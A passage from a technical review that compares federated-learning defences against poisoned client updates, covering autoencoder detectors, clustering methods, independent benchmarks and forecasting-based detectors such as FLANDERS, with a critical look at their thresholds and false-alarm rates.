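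The detector gave the most accurate model in every untargeted test. The geometric median coped with noise but failed under sign flipping. Krum's accuracy stayed the same whatever the attack, but was always lower than the detector's. Krum did withstand the backdoors, though, while the geometric median failed to stop the one on MNIST. The detector's F1 scores were:

| Attack | MNIST | Sentiment140 | FEMNIST |
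|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Sign flipping | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Additive noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lowest score, 0.87 for the FEMNIST backdoor, could reflect very different mistakes. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the detector would score about 0.87 if it caught every attacker but also flagged nine honest clients, or if it flagged no honest clients but missed seven attackers. Missing seven attackers is much more serious than discarding nine honest updates, but the paper does not report which kind of mistake the detector made.

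### Where clean updates come from

The clean examples come from central training on public data. Li and colleagues used the test data of the three datasets and recorded the weights after every step. They argue that an operator will generally have some public data, because designing a network requires data to try it on. That is reasonable, but data good enough for choosing a network may differ a lot from the clients' data. In the experiments, the server's examples and the clients' data came from the same collections. An operator training a phone keyboard would have public text, which is not much like private messages, so honest updates might be harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct than in these tests. The high F1 scores are therefore closer to a best case than to what an operator would typically see.

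Ben Ghali and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the server to have a large training set, and their detector needs a much smaller one. Before the first round, the server trains a copy of the initial model on 250 images and records its activations, the outputs of its internal layers, at several stages of training. It subtracts their geometric median and trains a conditional variational autoencoder, which also receives each image's class label, on the result. In each round, it runs the same images through every client's model and scores the activations. They found that 250 images were enough against untargeted attacks and 500 were enough against backdoors. These images came from the test set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would work if the server had a different kind of data.

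The autoencoder can also be trained without real data, as in a detector called FedNIA. The server feeds 100 random-noise inputs into each client's model and averages the activations. It trains the autoencoder on the current global model's response to the same noise. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025) tested this with 50 clients, of whom 2% to 20% were malicious, on two sets of small greyscale images and CIFAR-10. It generally did better than the robust aggregation rules they compared it with under label flipping, corrupted images and backdoors. Without an attack, training on one of the datasets started more slowly than with federated averaging, because the autoencoder still had to learn. The method also assumes that the global model is clean, which depends on the detector having worked in earlier rounds.

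### The mean threshold flags somebody every time

The rule of 2019 and 2020 flags clients even when nobody attacks, because at least one error is above the mean unless all the errors are equal. Ben Ghali and colleagues estimate that it excludes almost half of the honest clients, which would be about 50 updates per round in the running example.

High F1 scores can hide this because attackers raise the mean error, which is the threshold. Suppose honest clients have errors of about 0.1 and malicious ones 3.0. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, the mean is 0.97, and an honest client would need almost ten times the usual error to exceed it. With one attacker the mean is 0.13, and with none it is 0.1. The rule therefore works best under heavy attack and worst with few or no attackers, the usual situation for most real systems.

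Li and colleagues ran a test with only honest clients and reported a negligible loss of accuracy compared with federated averaging. The detector could still have a high false-alarm rate, because a model can lose many updates per round and still learn well if other clients supply similar ones. False alarms harm clients whose data nobody else has, and any operator who bans or refuses to pay flagged clients.

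A single extreme error can also raise the mean sharply. If 97 honest clients have errors of 0.1, two attackers have 3.0 and a third has 1,000, the mean is about 10, and the server accepts the first two attackers. The 2019 paper also suggests the median as a threshold. One extreme client cannot move the median far, but a median threshold discards about half the clients in every round.

Ben Ghali and colleagues replaced the threshold with a search for a gap between errors. The server sorts the errors and accepts clients from the lowest error upward until the next error is higher by more than 30% of the range between the lowest and the highest. They tested this rule on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, of whom half took part in each round and 30% were malicious. It caught every untargeted attacker, and it flagged no honest clients during attacks and under 1% when there was no attack.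 This is a clear improvement on the mean, but one very large error can still hide smaller malicious ones. In the example with an error of 1,000, the allowed gap is 300, so the errors of 3.0 pass as honest again. The tests did not cover this case, because all the attackers in a run used the same method with the same strength.

FedNIA's threshold is the mean error plus two standard deviations. Hallaji and colleagues also tried one and three, and found that a lower threshold caught more attackers but flagged more honest clients. They justify the threshold with Cantelli's inequality: at most 1/(1 + λ²) of any set of values can be λ or more standard deviations above the mean. For λ = 2 that is a fifth, so the rule can never flag more than a fifth of the clients in a round, however extreme their errors. Their tests stay within this limit, with at most 20% malicious clients. Li and colleagues ran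 tests with 30 and 50 attackers among 100 clients, where the rule would have missed at least 10 and 30 attackers, respectively.

### Whether a harmful update must stand out

Both detectors rely on the argument, mentioned earlier, that any update harmful enough to matter will be conspicuous. Li and colleagues based it on a theorem about linear models. Suppose malicious clients hold a share f of the total weight and add a distortion ψ to their parameters. After the next training step, the attack has shifted the model on average by

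f·(E[ψ] − E[η·(⟨ψ, x_1⟩·x_1 + … + ⟨ψ, x_B⟩·x_B)])

Here E is an average over the randomness in the data and the attack, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and x_1 to x_B are the examples in the batch. The first term is the distortion, and the second is the part of it that the next training step undoes. Both are proportional to ψ, so an attacker can do serious damage only with a large distortion, which raises the reconstruction error. If the distortion is random noise with an average of zero, both terms are zero.

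They add that the server sets the threshold only after all updates have arrived, so attackers cannot know it in advance. But attackers do not need the exact value, because those who control several clients can measure the normal spread of updates on those clients, as in the Little Is Enough attack.

More seriously, the theorem covers one step, while training lasts for hundreds of rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that small deviations can hide in the ordinary variation between clients and still add up over time. Suppose honest values for one parameter have a standard deviation of 1 across clients, and 20 of 100 clients shift theirs by 0.3 in the same direction every round. No single value looks unusual, and the mean moves by only 0.06 per round, less than its random error of 0.1. Over 100 rounds, the random errors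 mostly cancel and add up to about 1, while the shifts add up to 6.

They proved that for any rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds, there is a training problem where attackers can keep the model a fixed distance from the best solution however long training runs, even if all clients have the same kind of data. When clients are of equal size, both Li detectors are rules of this kind, because they judge each round separately. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the attackers can see the honest clients' updates. It refutes the general claim that harmful updates must be conspicuous, but it doesn't show that a given system will fail.

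Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum as a remedy. Each client sends a running average of its updates, which shrinks an honest client's random variation while a steady bias remains and becomes visible. Clients must take part many times, so the method suits a group of hospitals better than millions of phones, each of which may join only a few rounds.

### Results since 2025

In a 2026 survey, Raj and colleagues describe autoencoders as powerful defences against deceptive updates. Recent tests support this claim for simple attacks, but much less for restrained ones.

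*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) gives the clearest comparison. It simulates 20 small mobile-network base stations that jointly train a model to decide when each should sleep to save energy. The server picks the clients whose updates are closest in length to everyone else's, trains an autoencoder on those updates, and excludes clients with above-average reconstruction error. When five stations trained on falsified data, this restored the network almost to normal performance. It did worse against three attackers who deliberately kept their parameters close to the global model. Without a defence, that attack cut the network's throughput by 69%. The autoencoder restored throughput and energy efficiency to 81% and 82% of their normal levels, compared with at most 75% and 72% for Krum. A defence that runs on the clients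 and does not try to identify attackers reached at least 94%.

Selecting the training set by length is a weakness of this design, because a sign-flipped update has a normal length and could be included as an example of honest behaviour.

The gap-rule detector of Ben Ghali and colleagues also did well against backdoors, but only two of their four backdoor tests are informative. In the other two, the backdoor worked on less than 10% of the triggered images even without a defence. In the informative tests, the detector cut the backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 0.2% on MNIST and from 100% to 0.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Their untargeted attacks were sign flipping, noise, constant values and tenfold scaling, none of which adapts to what honest clients send. Hallaji and colleagues included attackers who adapt without knowing the server's defence, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. They leave stronger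 adaptive attackers and extremely uneven data to future work.

An attacker can also evade a reconstruction-error check without making an update resemble honest ones. Bouman and Heskes proved that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild some points that are arbitrarily far from all the training data. In the example with two nearly equal parameters, the network stores their average and outputs it twice, so it rebuilds (−2, −2) and (200, 200) without error. The first is an honest update with its sign flipped, and the second is an honest update that an attacker has multiplied by 100.

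Non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for inputs that it rebuilt too well. They found an image resembling none of the three digits with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. Whether such failures appeared depended on the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one pass over the data to the next. The F1 scores for sign flipping show that the 2020 detector did not have this particular blind spot, but they are not evidence about another network, or even about the same network after retraining. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each trained autoencoder for such inputs before relying on it. A server operator could also score known honest updates again after flipping their signs and after scaling them up, which takes little compute.

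## Clustering updates when clients hold different data

A server with no clean examples can still compare the updates in a round with one another. If most clients are honest and their updates are similar, malicious updates should differ from the rest, and a clustering algorithm can find them without a person reading a plot. This works less well when clients hold different data, because honest clients with unusual data also send updates that differ from the rest, and malicious updates are harder to distinguish when honest ones are widely spread.

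### Two ways of forming groups

K-means divides the reduced updates v_1 to v_n into k clusters. It places k centres, usually at random, and assigns each update to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its updates and repeats the assignment until nothing changes. This process lowers the total squared distance

‖v_1 − c(1)‖² + … + ‖v_n − c(n)‖²

where c(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains v_i. The operator has to choose k. Detectors usually set it to 2, for honest and malicious clients, and K-means then returns two clusters whether or not there are two kinds of client. If nobody attacks and the updates form one round cloud, it cuts the cloud roughly in half.

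Density-based clustering does not need the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance. The simplest form counts how many neighbours each update has within a fixed radius. Updates with enough neighbours become cores, cores within the radius of each other join into one cluster, and an update near no core counts as noise. A variant called HDBSCAN repeats this for every radius and keeps the clusters that persist as the radius changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe FLAME, a defence that applies HDBSCAN to the angles between complete updates. FLAME also shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median and adds a little random noise to the result.

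### Which cluster is malicious

Clustering, like a PCA plot, does not show which group is malicious. The most common rule is to exclude the smaller group. *FLGuard* (2024), for example, uses PCA to reduce learned representations of the updates to two numbers each, forms two clusters and assumes the larger one is benign.

Suppose dimension reduction turns each of 100 updates into a single number. The updates from sixty honest clients with ordinary data are at 0, those from thirty honest clients with unusual data are at 6, and those from ten malicious clients are at 2. K-means with k = 2 groups the malicious updates with the ordinary ones, because 2 is closer to 0 than to 6. The smaller cluster is then the thirty honest updates from unusual data, so a server that discards the smaller cluster loses a third of the honest updates and accepts all the malicious ones.

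With k = 3 or density clustering, the server would find all three groups, and the smallest would be the malicious one. But if only five clients had unusual data, they would be the smallest group, so the server cannot distinguish a rare kind of user from a small group of attackers by size alone. Treating the smallest group as malicious also fails in any round where random selection gives attackers the majority.

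An alternative is to exclude the cluster whose members are most alike, assuming that attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data. This helps against a large group of attackers who send nearly identical updates. It fails if the attackers vary their updates, or if a group of honest clients has very similar data.

*FedPCA* (2025), in which PCA stands for performance-capacity analysis rather than principal component analysis, separates clients into three groups using the model's loss on each client's data and a score for how widely those data are dispersed. Clients with common data have low loss and high dispersion, those with rare data have high loss and low dispersion, and mislabelled clients have unexpectedly high loss for their dispersion. The method usefully distinguishes rare data from mislabelled data, but it relies on figures that clients send and an attacker could falsify,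 so it is better suited to detecting careless labelling than sabotage.

Differences in clients' data help attackers as well as causing false alarms. In the min-max attack, the attacker pushes a malicious update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other. This gives the attacker more room when honest updates are far apart. Zhang and colleagues tested min-max on MNIST with clients that sent an update after every training step. Averaged over the defences, accuracy was 87.2% when all clients had the same mix of classes and 27.6% when the mix was uneven. Without an attack, it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so uneven data alone do not explain the drop.

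### A 2024 comparison of six defences

A 2024 study compared three detectors that use K-means with three defences that do not. The detectors reduce the dimensions of the updates with plain PCA, kernel PCA, or robust PCA followed by plain PCA. Kernel PCA can follow curved patterns that plain PCA misses because it uses only straight directions. Robust PCA splits the updates into a regular part and a sparse part of isolated deviations, so that a few extreme values cannot distort the directions that plain PCA then finds. The other three defences were Krum, the coordinate-wise median and CONTRA, which lowers the reputation of clients with suspiciously similar updates and selects them less often.

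The researchers used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, a census dataset for predicting income and a dataset of brain recordings for recognising epileptic seizures. Malicious clients trained the model to misclassify a few chosen examples and scaled up their updates, while also training to keep those updates close to an honest one. The default setup had 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, with fairly uneven data, and the researchers varied one factor at a time. They averaged results over ten runs of 20 rounds each.

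In that starting setup on Fashion-MNIST, the attack never succeeded against the three clustering detectors. On the other datasets, these detectors began to fail when 20% of clients were malicious, whereas Krum, CONTRA and the median began to fail at between 4% and 10%, and CONTRA sometimes at 2%. At 40%, the attack succeeded almost every time against all six defences.

The table gives the average loss of model accuracy, in percent, as the researchers raised the share of malicious clients from 0% to 50%.

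| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Census | Seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA + K-means | 6.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Kernel PCA + K-means | 7.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Robust PCA + PCA + K-means | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| CONTRA | 11.2 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Krum | 13.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13.0 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The collapse at 40% happens before attackers are a majority. The researchers suggest that as the number of malicious clients grows, more of them end up in the cluster that the server trusts. Once the larger cluster is malicious, the server discards the honest updates.

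To vary how much the clients' data differed, the researchers sorted the training data by class, cut them into slices and dealt the slices out to clients. Large slices gave each client only one or two classes, while slices of one example each gave every client the same mix. Accuracy was poor when the data were most uneven and levelled off once they were about 20% of the way to an even mix. Attacks succeeded less often as the clients' data became more alike. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy averaged over the whole range was 77.3% with kernel PCA, 71.5% with plain PCA, 67.9% with Krum and 66.7% with the median.

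Clustering was therefore the better choice in these tests, and it added little running time. In the starting setup, the slowest method, which used robust PCA, took only 14% longer than the fastest. But the comparison does not show how many honest clients the detectors excluded. Its precision and recall figures seem to describe the trained model's predictions, since the researchers also report them for the median, which does not flag clients.

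### STAR-FL: similarity within clusters

Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, designed a defence against backdoors that uses the similarity rule. In each round the server does the following:

1. It takes the last layer of each update and reduces it to two numbers with PCA.
2. It forms two clusters with K-means.
3. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of reduced updates within each cluster, and marks the cluster with the higher average as malicious.
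4. It measures each update's distance from the centre of its own cluster, and removes updates beyond a threshold.
5. It compares each client's update with a running average of that client's updates, and flags the smaller group of clients whose behaviour has changed.
6. It combines the remaining updates, but reverses the direction of change for any parameter on which the clients disagree.

Tabassum and Wu chose the similarity rule because the smaller cluster is not guaranteed to be malicious, but their rule still tends to flag the smaller cluster. PCA normally centres the data, so the larger cluster lies closer to the origin. Suppose seven updates lie around (−3, 0) and three around (7, 0), so that the overall mean is zero. Two members of the larger cluster at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two members of the smaller cluster at (7, 1) and (7, −1) are equally far apart,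 but their similarity is 0.96. The rule could therefore flag three honest clients that share the same unusual data.

In step 6, the server adds up the signs of the remaining updates for each parameter. If the total is within a threshold of 3 or 4 from zero, it moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, this happens even when the clients split seven to three. Honest clients with different data disagree more often, so this step probably also reverses some useful learning.

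The text excludes a client only if both the clustering and the comparison with past behaviour flag it, but the published algorithm excludes a client if either does. If each check independently flagged 20% of honest clients, requiring both flags would exclude 4% of them, while requiring at least one would exclude 36%.

Tabassum and Wu tested the defence with 20 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Attackers added a small plus sign to images of one class and relabelled them. Each cell of the table gives the model's accuracy, then the attack success rate, with 30% of clients malicious. RLR (robust learning rate) is an earlier defence that uses only the sign vote, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar.

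| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (uneven data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 92.3% / 100% | 78.1% / 77.5% | 59.3% / 52% |
| RLR | 91.0% / 48.6% | 74.7% / 43.6% | 51.7% / 21% |
| FoolsGold | 91.9% / 39.5% | 75.0% / 71.3% | 57.8% / 43% |
| STAR-FL | 90.0% / 3.6% | 72.6% / 4.1% | 53.6% / 7% |

This large improvement came with a loss of two to six points of accuracy. Clustering's contribution depends on the number of attackers. With 10% malicious clients, the sign vote alone held the attack to 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, about as well as the full defence (2.3% and 3.2%). At 30%, the results for RLR suggest that the vote is not enough and that filtering provides most of the protection.

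The defence lowers accuracy on the class under attack. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the model recognised 69.2% of ordinary dogs when the server used only the clustering steps, 63.8% when it added the comparison with past behaviour, and 57.7% when it also added the sign vote. The defence blocked the backdoor partly by discarding what the model had learned about dogs from honest clients. Tabassum and Wu don't report detection or false-alarm rates. They also don't report results without attackers, when K-means would still mark one cluster as malicious.

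For uneven data, the defence uses a statistical test to choose the number of clusters and no longer removes distant updates, because the original versions of both steps would exclude honest clients. The experiments drew each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a smaller parameter α gives more skewed data. At α = 0.5 with 30% malicious clients, the backdoor worked on 20.1% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.7%, against 72.6% with even data. There was no undefended run at α = 0.5, so it is unclear how much of that drop the defence caused.

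On CIFAR-10, training with STAR-FL took about 44 minutes and 1 GB of graphics memory, close to RLR and 10–15% faster than the trimmed mean or the median. Clients send nothing extra, but the server stores a running average for every client. In the running example, each average takes 44 MB, which adds up to 4.4 GB for 100 clients and 44 TB for a million phones.

### ASMR: scoring clients by their neighbours

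A server can avoid choosing between clusters by giving each client its own outlier score. One widely used score, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A point in a sparse region is not suspicious if its neighbours are in equally sparse regions.

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, adapted this idea to angles. They wanted a detector that does not need to know how many clients are faulty, which MultiKrum does. The server scales every client's parameters to the same length and computes the cosine distance between each pair. A client's density rd(p) is one divided by its average distance to all the others. Its outlier factor is the average, over every other client o, of

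rd(o) / rd(p)

The server sorts the factors, finds the largest gap between two neighbouring values and excludes every client above it.

For example, four honest clients are 0.1 from each other and 1.0 from a fifth, malicious client. Each honest client has an average distance of 0.325 and a density of 3.08, while the malicious client has a density of 1. Each honest client therefore has an outlier factor of 0.83 and the malicious client has one of 3.08, so the cutoff falls between them.

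In the experiments, ten clients trained a model to classify images of colorectal tissue into nine types. Some clients added noise to their updates or flipped their signs, and others trained on images with simulated defects such as grease spots. With three faulty clients of mixed kinds per round, ASMR detected 95.6% of them and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the good ones. MultiKrum, which was given the number of faulty clients, made no mistakes.

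ASMR outperformed MultiKrum when the number of faulty clients varied between rounds. Konstantin and colleagues gave each of four clients a 75% chance of being faulty in each round, while MultiKrum always removed three clients. ASMR caught 98% of the faulty updates with a false-alarm rate of 4%, and the final model was 90.1% accurate. MultiKrum caught 86.8% with a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, and its final model was 79.8% accurate. When sign flipping was the only attack, MultiKrum caught 87.7% of the attackers, but the model's final accuracy was 13.8%. In about a third of the rounds, all four clients are faulty and MultiKrum misses at least one, and a single sign-flipped update can do great damage.

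The method has three practical limits. Like the mean threshold on reconstruction errors, the largest-gap rule excludes at least one client even when all are honest. The experiments hardly tested this, since all four unreliable clients behaved well in only about one round in 250. The clients also had random shares of the same dataset, and Konstantin and colleagues leave heterogeneous data to future work. Finally, they assume that attackers work independently, whereas STAR-FL assumes that attackers are unusually alike.

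ASMR also counts all clients as neighbours, which makes it less local than the score it builds on. Suppose seven honest clients have ordinary data and three share an unusual kind, and that updates are 0.1 apart within each group and 1.0 apart between groups. ASMR gives the three a factor of 1.78 and the others 0.83, and excludes the three. A score based on each client's two nearest neighbours would give all ten a factor of 1 and exclude nobody, but it would also accept three attackers whose updates were similar to one another.

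### False alarms when nobody attacks

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) shows how many honest clients a clustering detector can wrongly exclude when clients' data differ naturally. The method replaces each parameter with a symbol for one of 45 equal ranges of values, which exaggerates small differences, and then computes cosine similarities between clients. Spectral clustering, which treats clients as a network linked by similarity, estimates the number of groups. If there is more than one, K-means forms two clusters and the server excludes the smaller. A robust aggregation rule then combines the remaining updates by taking the most common value of each parameter.

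They tested it on FEMNIST with 50 fixed clients. With 20% to 40% of clients malicious, it classified every client correctly under label flipping, Little Is Enough and one other attack, and at least 95% of them under min-max. With no attackers, it classified only 76% to 82% of clients correctly, so it wrongly flagged about ten honest clients in every round. The model's accuracy was only slightly lower than with federated averaging, at 83–84% compared with 84.5%.

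When 10% of clients were malicious and used the min-max attack, FLAegis made the correct classification 73% of the time. A detector that flagged nobody would have been right 90% of the time. FLAegis must have excluded between 19% and 31% of the honest clients, depending on how many attackers it caught.

Attackers can also exploit natural differences between clients through a mimic attack, in which they copy an honest client's unusual update. The copies look legitimate because they match a real update, but they give that client's data far too much weight. With 40% of clients malicious, FLAegis classified 82% of clients correctly under this attack. Model accuracy stayed at 81.5% with the robust aggregation rule but fell to 59.2% with plain averaging, so FLAegis needed this second stage.

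The same tests include FedDMC, a detector by Mu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) that applies PCA to the updates and then builds a tree of clusters. The server splits the clients repeatedly and marks those in any branch with too few members as outliers. It also averages each client's classification over past rounds, so that one odd update does not get an honest client marked as malicious. On FEMNIST, FedDMC classified 70–80% of clients correctly under most attacks and about 60% under label flipping. Under one attack the final model was worse than with no defence. Mármol Campos and colleagues blame the reduction to three components, which discarded too much information in their network. They were comparing FedDMC with their own method and may have tuned FedDMC less carefully, but the result shows that a PCA detector's settings may not transfer to another model.

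### What independent benchmarks found

Researchers who test other people's detectors have less reason to favour one. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented six detectors and tested them against backdoor attacks in which 10% of clients were malicious and took part at random. The tests used CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and ten clients per round, and FEMNIST with 30 per round. The table shows results under a fixed-trigger attack for the four detectors that group updates or measure distances between them. RFLBAT combines PCA with K-means, and DeepSight clusters clients with HDBSCAN after looking for signs of unusual training data. The last column is the false-alarm rate in rounds with no malicious clients.

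| Detector | CIFAR-10: precision / detection rate | FEMNIST: precision / detection rate | False alarms without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4% / 12% | 14% / 69% | 39% |
| DeepSight | 7% / 10% | 58% / 94% | 26% |
| RFLBAT | 26% / 36% | 18% / 24% | 8% |
| MultiKrum | 83% / 83% | 26% / 26% | 0% |

Dao and colleagues gave MultiKrum the true number of malicious clients in each round, which inflated its results and is also why it raised no false alarms when no clients were malicious.

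In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of participants were malicious on average, so a detector that flagged clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME and DeepSight did worse, flagging honest clients more readily than malicious ones, probably because the poisoned updates were subtle while honest clients with skewed data stood out. With FLAME, the backdoor worked on 84% of triggered images, compared with 58% under plain averaging. RFLBAT did better than chance but still missed almost two thirds of the attackers. No detector did well on both datasets, so a published detection rate on one is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

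Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks and concluded that almost none are robust when clients' data differ, but their results are more mixed. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight attacks that manipulate updates directly. Auror selects the parameters that separate clients best, and SignGuard compares the signs of the updates. Both then keep the largest cluster. Uneven data again means α = 0.5.

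| Defence | One training step per round, even data | One step, uneven data | Several steps, even data | Several steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Auror | 65.9% | 28.7% | 67.5% | 61.2% |
| SignGuard | 71.8% | 44.5% | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |

When clients sent an update after every training step, uneven data eliminated the benefit of all three clustering defences, and Auror and SignGuard did worse than no defence. When clients trained for several steps before sending an update, as in federated averaging, all three still beat plain averaging, and SignGuard lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the steadier updates that several steps produce. Test results from one training scheme may therefore not apply to another.

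A high detection rate may not stop a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, MultiKrum caught 82% of the attackers who used IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current model, yet the trigger worked on every image. It had already worked on up to 60% of images before any client sent a poisoned update, because the optimised trigger exploits weaknesses that the model has anyway and that filtering updates cannot remove.

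## Comparing each client with a forecast of its behaviour

Krum, the median and most clustering detectors compare each client's update with the others from the same round, which works only if most clients in that round are honest. A server that keeps records can instead check whether a client's latest update fits its earlier ones.

### The honest-majority assumption

Suppose 60 of 100 clients send +1 for a parameter and 40 send −1. A server that trusts the larger group is right if the 40 are malicious. If the 60 are malicious instead, the server excludes every honest client and moves the parameter by +1, five times as far as the +0.2 that plain averaging would give. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so no rule that uses only those numbers can be right in both. *FedUP* (2025) also concludes that existing detectors become ineffective once malicious clients are the majority.

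Attackers need a majority only among the clients picked for a round. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least six of the ten are malicious in about 15% of rounds. If anyone can join, an attacker can also register fake clients.

The server therefore needs evidence from outside the round. Autoencoder detectors use clean updates, which require suitable public data. A client's past updates are easier to obtain because the server has already received them.

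### Forecasting the next model

FLDetector, an early detector of this kind, predicts a client's update by correcting its previous one with an approximation of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. *FedSECA* (2024) describes a client's score as the distance between the predicted and actual updates, averaged over several rounds. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients in two with K-means and keeps the cluster with the lower scores, whatever its size.

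Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, argue that FLDetector performs poorly on heterogeneous data because it uses one Hessian for all clients. Their alternative, FLANDERS, forecasts all clients' models together. They published a revised version in a journal as *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025).

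In FLANDERS, the server arranges the models it receives in round t as a matrix Θ_t, with one row per parameter and one column per client. The forecast for the round is

Θ̂_t = A·Θ_{t−1}·B

Here A is a d × d matrix that lets each parameter's forecast depend on the other parameters, and B is an n × n matrix that lets each client's forecast depend on the other clients. This is a matrix autoregressive model of order one, which forecasts each round from the round before.

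The server chooses A and B to minimise the total squared error over recent rounds s:

sum over s of ‖Θ_s − A·Θ_{s−1}·B‖²

It cannot solve for both at once, so it uses alternating least squares. It holds B fixed and computes the best A, then holds A fixed and computes the best B:

A = (Σ Θ_s Bᵀ Θ_{s−1}ᵀ)·(Σ Θ_{s−1} B Bᵀ Θ_{s−1}ᵀ)⁻¹

B = (Σ Θ_{s−1}ᵀ Aᵀ A Θ_{s−1})⁻¹·(Σ Θ_{s−1}ᵀ Aᵀ Θ_s)

The published formulas place the transposes differently, as if the last factor in the forecast were Bᵀ. Gabrielli and colleagues repeat the two steps 100 times.

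A client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sent and the forecast of that model, ‖θ_i − θ̂_i‖². The server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores and combines their models with any aggregation rule. Before it refits A and B, it replaces each excluded model with the same client's previous one or with the global model. Otherwise, a client that sent similar poisoned models twice in a row would look predictable the second time.

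### An example with one parameter

With one parameter and three clients, each Θ is a row of three numbers. Suppose the clients sent 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 in the last round, A is 1, and B weights each client's own last value by 0.6 and each of the other clients' values by 0.1. The forecast for client 1 is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.6. Now suppose clients 2 and 3 are malicious.

| Client | Last round | Forecast | Sent now | Anomaly score |
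|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 2 (malicious) | 2.2 | 1.7 | −1.6 | 10.89 |
| 3 (malicious) | 1.8 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 9.00 |

With k = 1, the server keeps client 1 and the new value is 1.7. The median of the three values is −1.5, because the attackers are the majority. The example works because all three clients were honest in the last round and the server knows how many clients to keep.

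### Experiments with up to 80% malicious clients

Gabrielli and colleagues first tested whether honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones. They trained one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds and measured how much information each client's model carried about its next one. The honest client's models carried more under all four attacks, and the differences were statistically significant. This supports the idea, but the test covered only one client of each kind.

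The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All 100 clients took part in each of 50 rounds, and the data were unevenly distributed among them (α = 0.5). The attacks were Little Is Enough, min-max, strong Gaussian noise and an optimised attack, which searches for the update that moves the combined result furthest from where it would otherwise go. The attacker chose again in every round which clients to corrupt.

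| Malicious clients | FLANDERS: share caught | FLDetector: share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100%, except under the optimised attack (13% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10) | 18–22% |
| 60% | 100% | 59–62% |
| 80% | 100% | 79–80% |

FLANDERS did worst under the optimised attack with few attackers, where it caught 13% of them. Picking 20 clients at random would catch 20% on average. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that when attackers control most clients, the attack moves their models much further from the honest ones, which makes them easier to detect.

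The table below gives the accuracy of the global model with plain averaging. The ranges cover the four attacks.

| Dataset | No attack | 80% malicious | 80% malicious, with FLANDERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86% | 11–21% | 75–84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63% | 10–24% | 66–70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 10–11% | 32–33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6% | 1% | 9–11% |

Robust aggregation rules mostly failed when 80% of clients were malicious, although MultiKrum withstood the Gaussian noise on all four datasets. With 20% malicious clients, FLANDERS added little to Bulyan, a rule that picks several updates with Krum and combines them with a form of trimmed mean.

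These models were poorly trained even without an attack. The 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than half the 78% that Tolpegin and colleagues reached, so it is unclear how well the forecasts would separate clients in a model worth deploying.

### What the server knew in advance

Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS needs no prior knowledge of the number of malicious clients, but in their experiments they set k to the number of honest clients. The server therefore excluded exactly as many clients as there were attackers, so precision and detection rate are equal in every test. They also gave FLDetector the number of malicious clients.

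In a real system, the operator would have to guess k, the number of clients to keep. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, then even with a perfect ranking, keeping 60 excludes 20 honest clients and keeping 90 lets in ten malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues also suggest a fixed threshold on calibrated scores but did not test it.

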